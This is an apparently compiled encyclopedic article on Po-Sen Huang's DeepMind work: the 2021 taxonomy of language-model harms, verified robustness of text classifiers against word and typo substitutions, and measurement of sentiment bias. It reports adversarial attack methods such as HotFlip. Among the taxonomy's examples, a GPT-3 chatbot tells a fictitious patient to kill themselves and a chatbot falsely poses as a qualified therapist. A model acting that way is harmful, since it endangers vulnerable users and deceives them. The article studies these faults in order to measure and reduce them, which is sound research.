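# Po-Sen Huang's DeepMind work on language model harms, bias and robustness

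## Po-Sen Huang's career and the 2021 DeepMind list of language model harms

Po-Sen Huang is a machine learning researcher. Much of his work at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, concerned faults in systems that process language. These systems can change their answer when someone swaps a word, write more positively about some groups of people than about others, or produce abuse. He worked on measuring and reducing these faults.

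Huang's share in the work varies widely from paper to paper. He is first author of two papers from 2019, one on proving that a text classifier withstands small changes in wording and one on sentiment bias in generated text. In 2021 he was one of six equal contributors to a study of detoxification, the attempt to stop a language model from producing abusive text. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) has 23 authors, and Huang is the sixth. He is 19th of 80 on the 2021 paper about Gopher, a large DeepMind language model, and 13th of 34 on the 2022 paper about Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained to follow rules. Author lists this long do not show who did what, so the claims in these papers should be credited to the teams.

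Huang came to language model harms from audio research. According to his home page, he earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from National Taiwan University in 2008, then did graduate work at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign under Mark Hasegawa-Johnson. His papers from those years include several on separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment in a single-channel recording, and his 2015 doctoral thesis was titled *Shallow and deep learning for audio and natural language processing*. He then went to Clarifai, an image-recognition company, and later to Microsoft Research, which is still listed as his employer on his home page, now long out of date. His papers with Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind begin in 2019, and many of the early ones deal with image or text models that an adversary tries to fool.

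He has also worked on topics well outside harms and bias. His dblp page, *Po-Sen Huang*, in a large computer science bibliography, lists the 2022 paper on AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for coding competitions, and a 2024 *Nature* paper on watermarking, which adds a statistical signal to generated text so that a detector can later identify it. Another 2024 paper covers assistants that handle a user's personal data and should share only what is appropriate in each situation. The dblp page also includes work by other people with the same name, on subjects such as nursing education and laser scanning. In May 2025, *AlphaEvolve*, by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), described a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite an algorithm's code. Automated evaluators check the results, as Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) explains. Huang is fifth of the paper's 18 authors, and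 it lists his last documented affiliation, Google DeepMind.

### The basic concepts

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next piece of text. Given the words "the cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, such as a high one to "mat" and a low one to "parliament". To generate text, a program picks a continuation, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

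Researchers measure how well a model predicts by its loss. They take real text, look up the probability that the model gave to each piece that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(next piece | everything before it)

where N is the number of pieces. Perplexity is the same quantity on a more readable scale, *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives every correct next word a probability of one quarter, its loss is ln 4, about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4: it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better for both.

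The network represents each word, character or passage as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Words that people use in similar ways tend to get similar lists, so replacing one word with another amounts to moving a certain distance in a space of numbers. A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Toxicity classifiers estimate the probability that a text is toxic, usually defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. Weidinger and colleagues note that there is no agreed definition, and that whether a text is toxic can depend on the speaker and the setting. "Queer" was widely considered a slur before the people it targeted reclaimed it, and a factual sentence used in sex education may be considered profanity elsewhere.

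Much of the 2021 report follows from the fact that loss and perplexity measure how closely a model matches text people have written. If that text is full of insults and stereotypes, a model that reproduces them as often as they appear there scores better than one that does not.

### Twenty-one risks in six areas

The report is a taxonomy, an ordered list of kinds of harm. Weidinger and colleagues drew the entries from research in computer science, linguistics and the social sciences, from civil society groups and news reports, and from their own experience. They label eleven entries "observed", meaning the problem is well documented and already needs a remedy. They label the other ten "anticipated", meaning further analysis must establish how likely the harm is and when it would occur.

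| Risk area | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; lower performance for some languages and groups | None |
| Information hazards | Leaking private information | Correctly inferring private information; leaking or inferring other sensitive information |
| Misinformation harms | False or misleading information; material harm from bad information, e.g. in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal acts | None |
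| Malicious uses | None | Cheaper disinformation; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; code for cyber attacks or weapons; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Stereotypes implied by an assistant's gender or ethnic identity | Over-reliance on human-like systems; exploitation of users' trust |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental cost of operating models; unequal access to the benefits | Greater inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative economies |

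The list's entry on stereotyping cites one set of tests in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, completed an analogy by pairing "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases and "Jewish" with "money" in 5%. The entry also cites Huang's own sentiment paper as evidence that models trained on news and Wikipedia show bias by country, occupation and gender.

The main example of an information hazard is Scatterlab's chatbot Lee Luda, which revealed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. Such leaks can happen without an attacker. Researchers who sampled text from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, estimated that at least 0.1% of the samples were verbatim copies of training text, some with personal details.

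As an example of misinformation, Weidinger and colleagues cite a test in which medical practitioners asked a GPT-3 chatbot whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it answered "I think you should". They also expect language models to make false statements more generally, because a likely sentence need not be true. A model trained only on true sentences, such as "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", may still give a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat" because it fits the pattern. From this and similar arguments, they conclude that making models larger will not fully solve the problem. People may even suffer more from the mistakes of a model that is right 99% of the time than from those of one that is right half the time, because they come to rely heavily on the more accurate one.

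The remaining three areas had less evidence in 2021. In the entry on cyber attacks, under malicious uses, a hypothetical user asks for a virus to disrupt the Panama Canal's logistics and gets working code. In an example from the entry on human-like systems, an anxious user is looking for a therapist, and a chatbot falsely presents itself as a qualified one. That entry also cites a finding that people respond socially to a human-like chatbot even when they know it is a machine. Language models could also damage creative economies by producing text close enough to an author's work to replace it in the market but different enough to escape copyright law.

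The labels "observed" and "anticipated" are imprecise. "Leading users to unethical or illegal acts" is labelled observed, but the evidence is that GPT-3 did little better than chance at matching virtues to actions, and it includes no case of a user who acted on bad advice. Disinformation is labelled anticipated, although a student's blog post written by GPT-3 had already reached the top of the technology site Hacker News, with few readers noticing that a model had written it. "Observed" can reasonably be read to mean that researchers had documented the model's behaviour, and sometimes the resulting harm as well.

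### Where a harm starts, and where to stop it

Weidinger and colleagues trace the risks to six origins: the choice of training data, a model's vulnerability to revealing what it learned in training, the training objective, the computing cost, users' intentions, and who can build or afford applications. The origin often suggests a remedy. For example, a model leaks an address because it was in the training data, so developers can remove private data before training. They can also use differential privacy, a family of training methods that limits how much any single record can affect the finished model, or restrict who may use the model and for what.

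Two harms that look alike to the victim can need different remedies. Deleting a person's address from the training data stops a model from leaking it, but doesn't stop a model from inferring someone's religion or sexual orientation from patterns in what other people have written. For that harm, it may be better to block certain kinds of inference in a given product. It is also sometimes more practical to address a harm downstream than at its origin. For example, according to the report's entry on leaks, cleaning the data and training with differential privacy may both be impractical for text scraped from the web.

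Some remedies depend on people outside the laboratory. A product designer can decide not to give an assistant a submissive female persona, and governments and civil society also need to work on misinformation. But Weidinger and colleagues place much of the responsibility on the organisations that build the models, because few others had enough access in 2021 to test them. They also believe that every risk on the list has a feasible path to mitigation. This is an optimistic claim from a developer, and they partly qualify it by adding that strict enough assurances may be unattainable in very high-stakes uses.

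The report's most practical warning is that fixing one harm can aggravate another, and its main example is toxicity. Toxicity classifiers wrongly flag harmless text from marginalised groups more often than other text, especially when it is in African American English. If developers use such a classifier to filter what a model learns from or writes, they reduce toxic text but also remove a disproportionate amount of harmless language by and about those groups. The model can then serve them worse, which aggravates the harm of "lower performance for some groups". Part of the evidence came from a detoxification study that Huang and his colleagues had just finished.

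Refusals have a similar drawback. A chatbot that won't complete "the Holocaust was" but will complete "the Cultural Revolution was" avoids some hate speech but also withholds history. Weidinger and colleagues find the same pattern in energy use, where cheaper training may lead developers to train bigger models. One improved score is therefore weak evidence for a safety measure until someone has checked its effect on related harms on the list.

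### Limits, criticism and the 2022 revision

Weidinger and colleagues began the work in autumn 2020, finished it in summer 2021, and call it a snapshot. They do not weigh benefits against harms. They leave out systems that combine language with images or robotics, and risks that depend on superintelligence or on capabilities several years away. They also leave out risks specific to one application and harms from the training stage, such as the working conditions of people who label data.

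The list's exclusion of future capabilities has become outdated fastest. In 2021, according to the report, code from language models still needed human curation to run smoothly. Less than four years later, Huang co-authored the paper on AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues describe as an autonomous pipeline for improving algorithms. Anyone who uses the list today has to add the harms such systems could cause when nobody reviews each step.

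The 2021 report's exclusion of specific applications also drew criticism. Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, call taxonomies like this one invaluable for mapping the field but "too broad" for judging any particular product. They distinguish between hazards, harms and risks, terms that people often use interchangeably. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a swimming pool. A harm is the bad outcome, such as a drowning. A risk combines the chance of that outcome with its severity, so it depends on the setting. Invented facts, for example, may be a high risk in answers about politics and a low one in a tool for writing fiction. The 2021 report is mostly a list of hazards and harms under these definitions, since it does not estimate the probability or severity of its 21 entries.

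Their alternative is a set of short documents, each about one risk. A card describes who could suffer which harm, what has to happen for the harm to occur, and which prompts have produced harmful output from a real model. Anyone may add or edit cards, so that companies and universities do not alone decide which risks matter. That concern partly applies to the 2021 list, whose authors all had a DeepMind affiliation, and Weidinger and colleagues had themselves written that it needed more outside perspectives. Derczynski and colleagues still reprint all 21 entries and use them as one of two schemes for classifying new cards, so the cards supplement the list rather than replace it. An auditor would plausibly need the list to avoid overlooking a whole category and the cards to decide what to test.

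A revised version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, appeared in 2022 at FAccT, the main computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. dblp lists the same 23 people in a different order, with Huang fifth. That year he was also fourth of 12 authors on *Characteristics of Harmful Text*. The paper is about how to build better benchmarks for such harms, a gap identified in the 2021 report.

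### Two anticipated risks in detail

Weidinger and colleagues base the entry on code for cyber attacks mainly on a warning about cost. The makers of a coding assistant based on GPT-3 thought that such tools could lower the cost of polymorphic malware, which changes its features to evade detection. A language model can also help an attacker without writing any malicious code. In one experiment, GPT-2 generated false reports of cyber threats that expert analysts believed, and the researchers argued that such reports could draw analysts away from real weaknesses. The 2021 report suggests denying access to people who want to cause harm as one remedy for deliberate misuse, but a developer cannot do this once anyone can download the model.

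The entry on over-reliance cites evidence that people find information more credible when it comes from a more human-like chatbot. The next entry, on exploiting users' trust, cites a study in which people disclosed more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that users may hold the chatbot itself responsible for what it writes and overlook its developers' responsibility. They concede that research on how people interact with powerful chatbots was still sparse. The resulting harm would not always fit a single entry, because the taxonomy sorts harms by how they arise and a long conversation with one vulnerable person can involve several mechanisms at once. If someone in distress confides in a chatbot for weeks, bad medical advice would fall under misinformation, which the report already labelled "observed", while a truthful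 answer to a question about suicide methods would fall under sensitive information. Encouraging a user's delusions has no entry of its own, and the nearest passage is a remark that a model can make people more confident in an unsubstantiated opinion they already hold.

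## Proving that a text classifier withstands word and letter substitutions

Two years before the list of 21 risks, Huang led a project on a much narrower problem, which is that one mistyped letter can reverse a classifier's rating of a film review. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "you've seen them a million times", which a model rated as negative until "seen" was changed to "sern".

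A common defence is adversarial training. An attack program searches for a change to each training sentence that makes the model fail, and the model learns from both the altered sentence and the original. The 2019 experiments used HotFlip, which uses the model's gradients to estimate which swaps will hurt its predictions most. HotFlip does not try every combination, and it missed "sern", so a model that withstands it may still fail on a typo it never tried.

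Checking every variant would settle the matter, but the number of variants grows exponentially with the number of typos. Huang and colleagues allowed each character to change into one neighbouring key on the keyboard. One sentence in their test set has 205 characters that can change in this way, so with up to three typos it has

1 + 205 + C(205, 2) + C(205, 3) = 1,436,026

variants, counting the original. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For news articles, which are longer, they could not check more than two typos.

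### Bounding all the variants at once

They started from a specification, a precise statement of what the model must do over a defined set of inputs. (Huang's sentiment paper from the same year applies the idea to fairness.) Let δ be the largest number of substitutions allowed. For every variant with at most δ substitutions, and for every wrong class y, the specification requires

score(y) − score(true class) ≤ 0.

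In other words, the true class must keep the highest score.

Since nobody can list all the variants, the method encloses them in a simpler shape and tries to prove the specification for every point inside it. Work on image classifiers had used a box, which gives each number in the input its own range. A box suits text badly when only a few words may change, because it also contains the sentences in which every word has changed at once. Huang and colleagues used a simplex, the general form of a triangle. Write x0 for the original sentence as a list of numbers, made by joining the embeddings of its words or characters. Each sentence p that differs from x0 by a single substitution gives one corner, at

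x0 + δ(p − x0),

and x0 itself is the last corner. A sentence with M possible single substitutions has M + 1 corners, however large δ is. The simplex contains every real variant because a sentence with δ substitutions lies exactly at the average of the δ corresponding corners.

A program then passes each corner through the first layer of the network. That layer computes weighted sums and applies a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A weighted sum reaches its highest and lowest values at the corners of a simplex, and ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. Each unit's largest and smallest outputs across the corners are therefore correct upper and lower limits for that unit.

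From the second layer on, the program uses interval arithmetic. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, it combines the upper limit of each input that has a positive weight with the lower limit of each input that has a negative one. For the lowest value, it does the reverse. This layer-by-layer procedure is called interval bound propagation (IBP). After the last layer, each class has a highest and a lowest possible score. If the lowest score of the true class is at least as high as the highest score of every other class, no allowed substitution can change the prediction. The check takes about as much computation as running the model twice.

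### A worked example

Suppose a sentence has two words, each represented by a single number, so that the sentence is (1, 0). Replacing the first word with a synonym gives (0.6, 0), and replacing the second gives (1, −0.4). Both words may change, so δ = 2 and the corners are (1, 0), (0.2, 0) and (1, −0.8).

The first layer has two units, h1 = ReLU(a + b) and h2 = ReLU(a − b), where a and b are the two numbers. The true class's score is h1 + 1.5, and the rival's is 0.5 × h2. At the three corners, h1 is 1, 0.2 and 0.2, while h2 is 1, 0.2 and 1.8. The true class's score is therefore at least 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7 and the rival's is at most 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, so verification succeeds.

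Now replace 1.5 with 0.5. The true score may be as low as 0.7 while the rival's may be as high as 0.9, so verification fails. Yet the model classifies all four real sentences correctly:

| Point | Real sentence? | True score | Rival score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Yes | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0) | Yes | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| (1, −0.4) | Yes | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| (0.6, −0.4) | Yes | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0) | No | 0.7 | 0.1 |
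| (1, −0.8) | No | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The verification fails because of the last point, where the second word has moved twice the distance to its synonym and which matches no actual sentence. Researchers call such a bound loose, meaning that it is correct but wider than it needs to be. A successful verification proves that no attack exists, but a failed one leaves the question open.

Interval arithmetic loosens the bounds further because it does not track which values occur together. In the example, it would allow h1 = 1 alongside h2 = 1.8, although no point in the triangle produces both. The error tends to grow with each layer.

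Huang and colleagues therefore trained models to have tight bounds. Their training loss is

L = κ · L_normal + (1 − κ) · L_spec.

L_normal is the usual classification loss on the original sentence. L_spec is the same loss computed from the worst case, with the true class's score at its lower limit and every other class's score at its upper limit. In the failed example, the original scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.31, and the worst-case scores of 0.7 and 0.9 give 0.80. Training begins as ordinary training, with κ = 1, and steadily lowers κ to 0.25, which raises the weight on L_spec to three quarters.

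### What the experiments found

The tests used single sentences from film reviews, which the models classified as positive or negative, and news articles on four topics. The table gives the percentage of texts that each model classified correctly with the text unchanged, under the HotFlip attack, and under an exhaustive check of all variants.

| Texts | Test | Ordinary training | Random changes added to the data | Adversarial training | IBP training |
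|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, up to 3 typos | No changes | 79.8 | 79.8 | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| | HotFlip | 36.5 | 37.8 | 74.9 | 73.1 |
| | Exhaustive | 10.3 | 13.7 | 25.8 | 73.1 |
| Reviews, up to 3 synonyms | No changes | 84.8 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 81.7 |
| | HotFlip | 71.3 | 72.7 | 76.8 | 77.2 |
| | Exhaustive | 69.8 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 76.5 |
| News, up to 2 typos | No changes | 89.5 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 87.6 |
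| | HotFlip | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 87.1 |
| | Exhaustive | 65.1 | 72.0 | 81.6 | 87.1 |

On reviews with typos, the adversarially trained model is 74.9% accurate against the HotFlip attack, but only 25.8% accurate in the exhaustive check. About two thirds of the sentences it classified correctly under HotFlip were misclassified with some other combination of typos. The IBP-trained model scores 73.1% on both tests, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews is 74.2%, against 79.8% with ordinary training. The abstract describes the loss of accuracy as "only little difference", which is fair for the news articles but generous for the 5.6-point drop on reviews.

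The case for IBP training is weaker with synonyms. Under exhaustive checking, its accuracy is only slightly higher than that of adversarial training (76.5% versus 74.6%), and its accuracy on unaltered text is 3.3 points lower. Synonym substitution produces at most 5,136 variants of a sentence, so HotFlip already finds most of the damaging ones. A proof helps most when there are too many variants for an attack program to search well.

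Another experiment tested why IBP could verify so few sentences for models trained without it. Standard word embeddings do not necessarily place synonyms close together, and distant synonyms produce a large simplex and loose bounds. Huang and colleagues switched to counter-fitted embeddings, which other researchers had adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. IBP could then verify up to 33.2% more examples, with a slight loss of ordinary accuracy. The adjustment used PPDB, a paraphrase database that also supplied the synonyms for the attack, so the gain might be smaller with synonyms from another source.

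### Limits of the 2019 proofs

All of the models were shallow. Each had one convolutional layer, which processes five or ten neighbouring symbols at a time, followed by a few simpler layers. Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to be looser for deeper networks. They left recurrent networks and self-attention, the central mechanism in today's language models, to future work. They also assumed that each word or character has one fixed embedding, regardless of its neighbours.

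The set of changes was also narrow. It did not include paraphrasing, adding words or deleting words, and each character could turn into only one other character. Even within that set, the value of a proof depends on the list of synonyms. One pair in the experiments swaps "fails loudly" for "fails aloud", and a reader could reasonably object that these differ in meaning.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) independently applied IBP to text around the same time, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, and removed some of these limits. They let every word in a text be replaced by any of up to eight similar words, which gives a typical film review about 10^31 variants. A box suits this problem because the number of changes is not capped. They also derived bounds for attention and for LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time. For 74.2% of reviews, their best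 model was provably correct on every variant. Its accuracy against an attack was 75.0%, so the bounds were tight. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%, a larger loss than Huang's team had reported.

Jia and colleagues trained an extra layer that reshapes the embeddings to fit inside tighter boxes. Without it, they could not certify more than 52.2% of reviews in their development set. Giving all synonyms the same embedding would stop swaps from having any effect, but they found that chains of near-synonyms would then merge 19,122 of 50,000 words into a single group that included both "good" and "terrible". Both teams found that the choice of embeddings largely determines how much a verifier can prove.

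### Deleted words and output length

In a follow-up, *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* (2020), Welbl, Huang and colleagues studied the opposite fault, a model that pays too little attention to its input. They tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One model was 86.4% confident that "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy" follows from a longer description of the boy. Deleting words from the description raised its confidence to 91.9%. For a fifth of the test examples, they could delete at least 78% of the first sentence's words without lowering the model's confidence. A model that behaves like this has probably learned shortcuts in the data.

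The new specification is that no deletion may raise the probability of the original prediction:

P(prediction | shortened text) ≤ P(prediction | full text).

The model uses attention, which takes a weighted average of the words. When a word is deleted, the remaining weights grow by a factor that a program can calculate exactly. The program finds the highest and lowest results over all possible deletions, then passes them through the remaining layers using interval bound propagation (IBP). Checking 300 examples this way took three seconds, while an exhaustive search took almost 13 hours even with a cap of 200,000 variants per example.

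On SNLI, a standard set of sentence pairs, IBP training raised the share of examples that were both correct and verified from 2.83% to 18.36%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 77.22% to 75.51%. On a more varied set, the verified share reached 17.44%, but accuracy fell from 60.00% to 44.95%. Loose bounds explain little of the low verified share, at least for short texts. Among examples of up to 12 words or punctuation marks, IBP verified 19.29%, and an exhaustive check found that only 20.68% met the specification, so the models violated it on most of these examples.

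Huang also co-authored a 2019 paper led by Chenglong Wang. According to Welbl and colleagues, it proved limits on how long the output of translation and image-captioning systems can become when the input changes within a given set. This matters because a small change that makes a system write endlessly could waste a great deal of computing time.

### How far guarantees reach in 2026

Exact proofs still cover only small models. Welbl and colleagues had named depth as an obstacle to verifying BERT, a widely used 2018 language model from Google, and later tests confirmed this. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gave no usable result on BERT because the intervals grow exponentially with depth.

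Newer methods replace intervals with sloping limits that record how an output varies with the input. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, used them on transformers of up to six layers, the type of network behind current language models. They proved that a prediction holds when one word's embedding moves within a certain distance, which for the six-layer models was up to 3.6 times what an earlier method could prove. With a six-layer model, the more precise version of their method took about 16 minutes per task on film reviews. They concede that few real words may lie within that distance, in which case the proof gives little assurance about actual synonyms. They describe the verification of transformers as still "at a very early stage".

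Progress has also been slow for a theoretical reason. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) examined a single attention head, the unit that determines which words a transformer draws on. If the embeddings can move anywhere within boxes, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. The exact worst case for one head can be computed efficiently when an attacker can only choose from a list of substitutions, as in Huang's experiments. This is encouraging for synonym lists, but even GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, has 144 heads, and Ataei's certificates cover them one at a time.

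For large models, researchers mostly use randomized smoothing, which needs no access to the model's internals. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, build on a version that makes many copies of a sentence, hides a random selection of words in each, and lets the model's answers vote. Suppose the sentence has n words, each copy keeps s of them, and an attacker changes d. The chance that a copy includes a changed word is

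Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s).

All other copies look the same as before the attack, so no answer's share of the vote can move by more than Δ. With two possible answers, the winner is safe if its share exceeds 0.5 + Δ. If each copy keeps five words of a 20-word sentence, the guarantee requires a share above 75% for one changed word and about 95% for two. Three changed words would require more than 100%, so no guarantee is possible.

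Wang and colleagues fill the hidden places with synonyms and discard copies whose meaning has drifted, to make the vote more decisive. Their proof that this extends the guarantee assumes that the filtering favours the winning answer. Unlike Huang's guarantee, theirs applies to the vote rather than to a single answer from the model, and it holds only with a chosen level of confidence because the vote shares are estimated from a sample. It also requires many more runs of the model. The smoothing baseline in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses 2,000 runs per input, compared with two for IBP.

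Other work covers a wider range of text changes. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes LipsLev, a 2024 method that limits how much each inserted, deleted or replaced character can alter a classifier's scores. LipsLev too applies to convolutional classifiers.

A result described as "certified" is not always a proof. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reports 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on a task of sorting questions by topic. This figure is the accuracy against one attack program, measured only on texts that the model had already classified correctly. The model's ordinary accuracy was 63.3%. Huang's team had warned against relying on such a number in 2019. Even a genuine proof can fail in deployment, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that interval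 bounds calculated with one order of additions can miss values that the deployed network produces with another.

Guarantees are even harder to prove for open-ended text, because each word a language model writes affects all the words after it, whereas a classifier chooses from a short list of answers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which deals with tampering in the training data, adds that a different first word may be harmless, so a guarantee that the text never changes would forbid too much. Its method tries to certify that an attacker cannot force a particular harmful output. The certificates in *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) cover random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning, but not an attacker who picks the worst wording. For its chatbot Sparrow, DeepMind relied on people trying to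 make it break its rules, which can find failures but cannot prove that none remain.

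## Measuring and reducing sentiment bias, and the bias and toxicity tests on Gopher

Nobody could prove guarantees for open-ended text in 2019, so Huang's other project that year measured bias by sampling. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 the prompt "My friend is a baker, and we" and collected 1,000 continuations, then collected 1,000 more with "an accountant" in place of "a baker". A commercial sentiment classifier from Google scored the text about bakers as more positive.

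This is a counterfactual evaluation, which changes only one sensitive attribute in the prompt, here the occupation. Detecting bias requires comparing many continuations, because a single gloomy sentence about an accountant isn't evidence of it. The comparison requires a way to measure the distance between two sets of scores.

### From two sets of scores to one number

A simple method would be to compare the shares of text that score above a threshold for positive sentiment, but the result would depend on the threshold. Suppose two continuations about bakers score 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and two about accountants score 0.4 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, all the baker text is positive but only half the accountant text is. With a threshold of 0.65, half of each is positive and the gap disappears.

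Huang and Zhang's team did not want their fairness goal to rest on a number that users might set differently later. They used the Wasserstein-1 distance, which averages the gap over every possible threshold τ between 0 and 1:

W₁ = average over τ of | share of baker scores above τ − share of accountant scores above τ |

In the small example, the gap is 0.5 for thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.7 to 0.8, and zero elsewhere, so the distance is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Moving the scores gives the same result, because 0.4 must rise by 0.2 to reach 0.6 and 0.7 must rise by 0.1 to reach 0.8, an average of 0.15. For GPT-2's bakers and accountants, the distance was 0.13.

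The measure also detects differences between sets of scores that have the same mean. For example, the scores 0.5 and 0.5 have the same mean as 0.1 and 0.9, but the distance between the two pairs is 0.4.

A model counts as fair under this specification if the distance stays below a chosen limit for every swap, which sampling can estimate but not prove. Huang and colleagues summarise the distances in two scores, and a lower value is better for both:

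- The individual fairness score takes each prompt template separately, measures the distance between every pair of attribute values, and averages the results. With 29 occupations and 10 templates, that means 4,060 distances.
- The group fairness score pools all the text about one group, measures its distance from the pooled text about all groups, and averages over the groups.

The group score can hide bias because it pools results across templates. If a model's text about bakers is more positive than its text about other occupations in one template and more negative in another, the two differences may cancel out, while the individual score still counts both.

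### Two penalties for unequal treatment

In the training loss, the team replaced the distance with a comparison of the model's internal embeddings of the prompts, because everything a language model writes after a prompt depends on those embeddings. Using the distance itself would have taken far too much computation, since it requires generating a thousand sentences for every training example.

Training had three steps. The team first trained a language model in the usual way. Next they trained a small sentiment classifier that reads the model's embeddings instead of its text, using labels from Google's classifier and only sentences with strongly positive or negative scores. Finally, they continued training the language model on texts containing the sensitive words, with the loss

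L = L_LM + λ · L_fairness.

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word, and λ sets the weight of the fairness penalty. At each sensitive word, the program swaps in a word from another group and compares the two versions.

One form of the penalty compares the embeddings directly:

L_fairness = 1 − cos(h, h′),

where h is the average of the last two layers' embeddings for the original text and h′ is the same for the swapped text. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. This version needs no sentiment classifier and would work for other kinds of bias. Its weakness is that the easiest way to reach zero is to represent "baker" and "accountant" identically, and the model then has no reason to write anything different about them.

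This did happen at λ = 1,000, where the model was almost perfectly fair but useless. Given a prompt about starting a new job, with the same random seed, it continued both the "sheriff" and the "designer" versions with "back for a hiring and replication at the SureStart".

The other form passes both embeddings through the sentiment classifier and penalises only the difference between the outputs. In principle, the model can still associate bakers with bread and accountants with tax, as long as the sentiment is similar for both. How well this works depends on how cleanly the classifier separates sentiment from the other information in the embeddings.

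### What the training achieved and what it cost

The experiments used two models, one with 708 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), trained on English news, and one with 257 million, trained on Wikipedia. The prompts covered 10 countries, 29 occupations and 34 first names, half male and half female. Each attribute had 10 templates, and the models generated 1,000 continuations for each filled-in template.

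The team chose the ten countries by running the untreated model on a long list and keeping those with the most positive or most negative text, such as Denmark and Syria. The country scores therefore show how large the gaps can get, but they are a poor guide to the gap between a typical pair of countries.

Both penalties lowered both fairness scores, and a larger λ usually lowered them further. The table shows the resulting loss in quality on the news corpus. "Related" is the percentage of continuations close enough in meaning to the prompt, according to a separate embedding model. The perplexity figures are for the models trained on occupations.

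| Penalty | λ | Perplexity | Related, occupations | Mentions the occupation | Related, countries | Related, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.9 | 17.9 | 9.9 | 33.9 | 14.3 |
| Embedding | 1 | 17.6 | 12.8 | 5.6 | 29.7 | 13.6 |
| | 10 | 17.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 25.7 | 10.6 |
| | 100 | 18.5 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 24.2 | 7.5 |
| Sentiment | 10 | 17.6 | 14.5 | 6.4 | 33.7 | 14.6 |
| | 100 | 17.7 | 10.8 | 4.5 | 29.0 | 13.2 |
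| | 1,000 | 17.9 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 23.7 | 9.5 |

The training reduced the share of related continuations from 17.9% to between 5.9% and 14.5%. Perplexity reflected little of this damage, staying near 18 even on the test articles that contain an occupation. For a similar fairness score, the sentiment penalty preserved more of the meaning than the embedding penalty.

The team also asked people to rate the sentiment. For the prompts "You are a designer, and you" and "You are an accountant, and you", the distance fell from 0.333 to 0.056 after training with the sentiment penalty. For "Libya is" and "Iceland is", it fell from 0.291 to 0.155. Each prompt had only 50 sentences. Two samples of that size from the same distribution would often differ by about 0.06, so the remaining distance of 0.056 could be due to chance, though the original 0.333 is much too large for that.

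However, the occupation model in this check used λ = 100, which cut related continuations by about 40%, as the table shows. Some of the fairness gain may therefore come from text that has less to do with the occupation.

### How far the test can be trusted

A sentiment classifier may itself be biased and score a sentence lower because it mentions a particular group. To check for this, the team used three classifiers: Google's, one built on BERT, and a simple count of positive and negative opinion words. The word count is less accurate (69.6% on a standard test, against 92.7% for the BERT classifier), but it contains no group names and has no learned associations. All three showed the same trends, so a biased classifier is unlikely to explain the main result.

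The templates are harder to defend. Huang and colleagues kept them out of the training data so that the models could not have memorised them, but they concede that such prompts lack context and that a test built on them is "not comprehensive". *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) supports that concession. It compared three short artificial tests of gender and occupation bias with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners. Across seven models, the artificial tests were no better than chance at identifying the model that was least biased on the realistic tasks. Results on one realistic task mostly did not predict results on another either, so a better general-purpose template may not exist.

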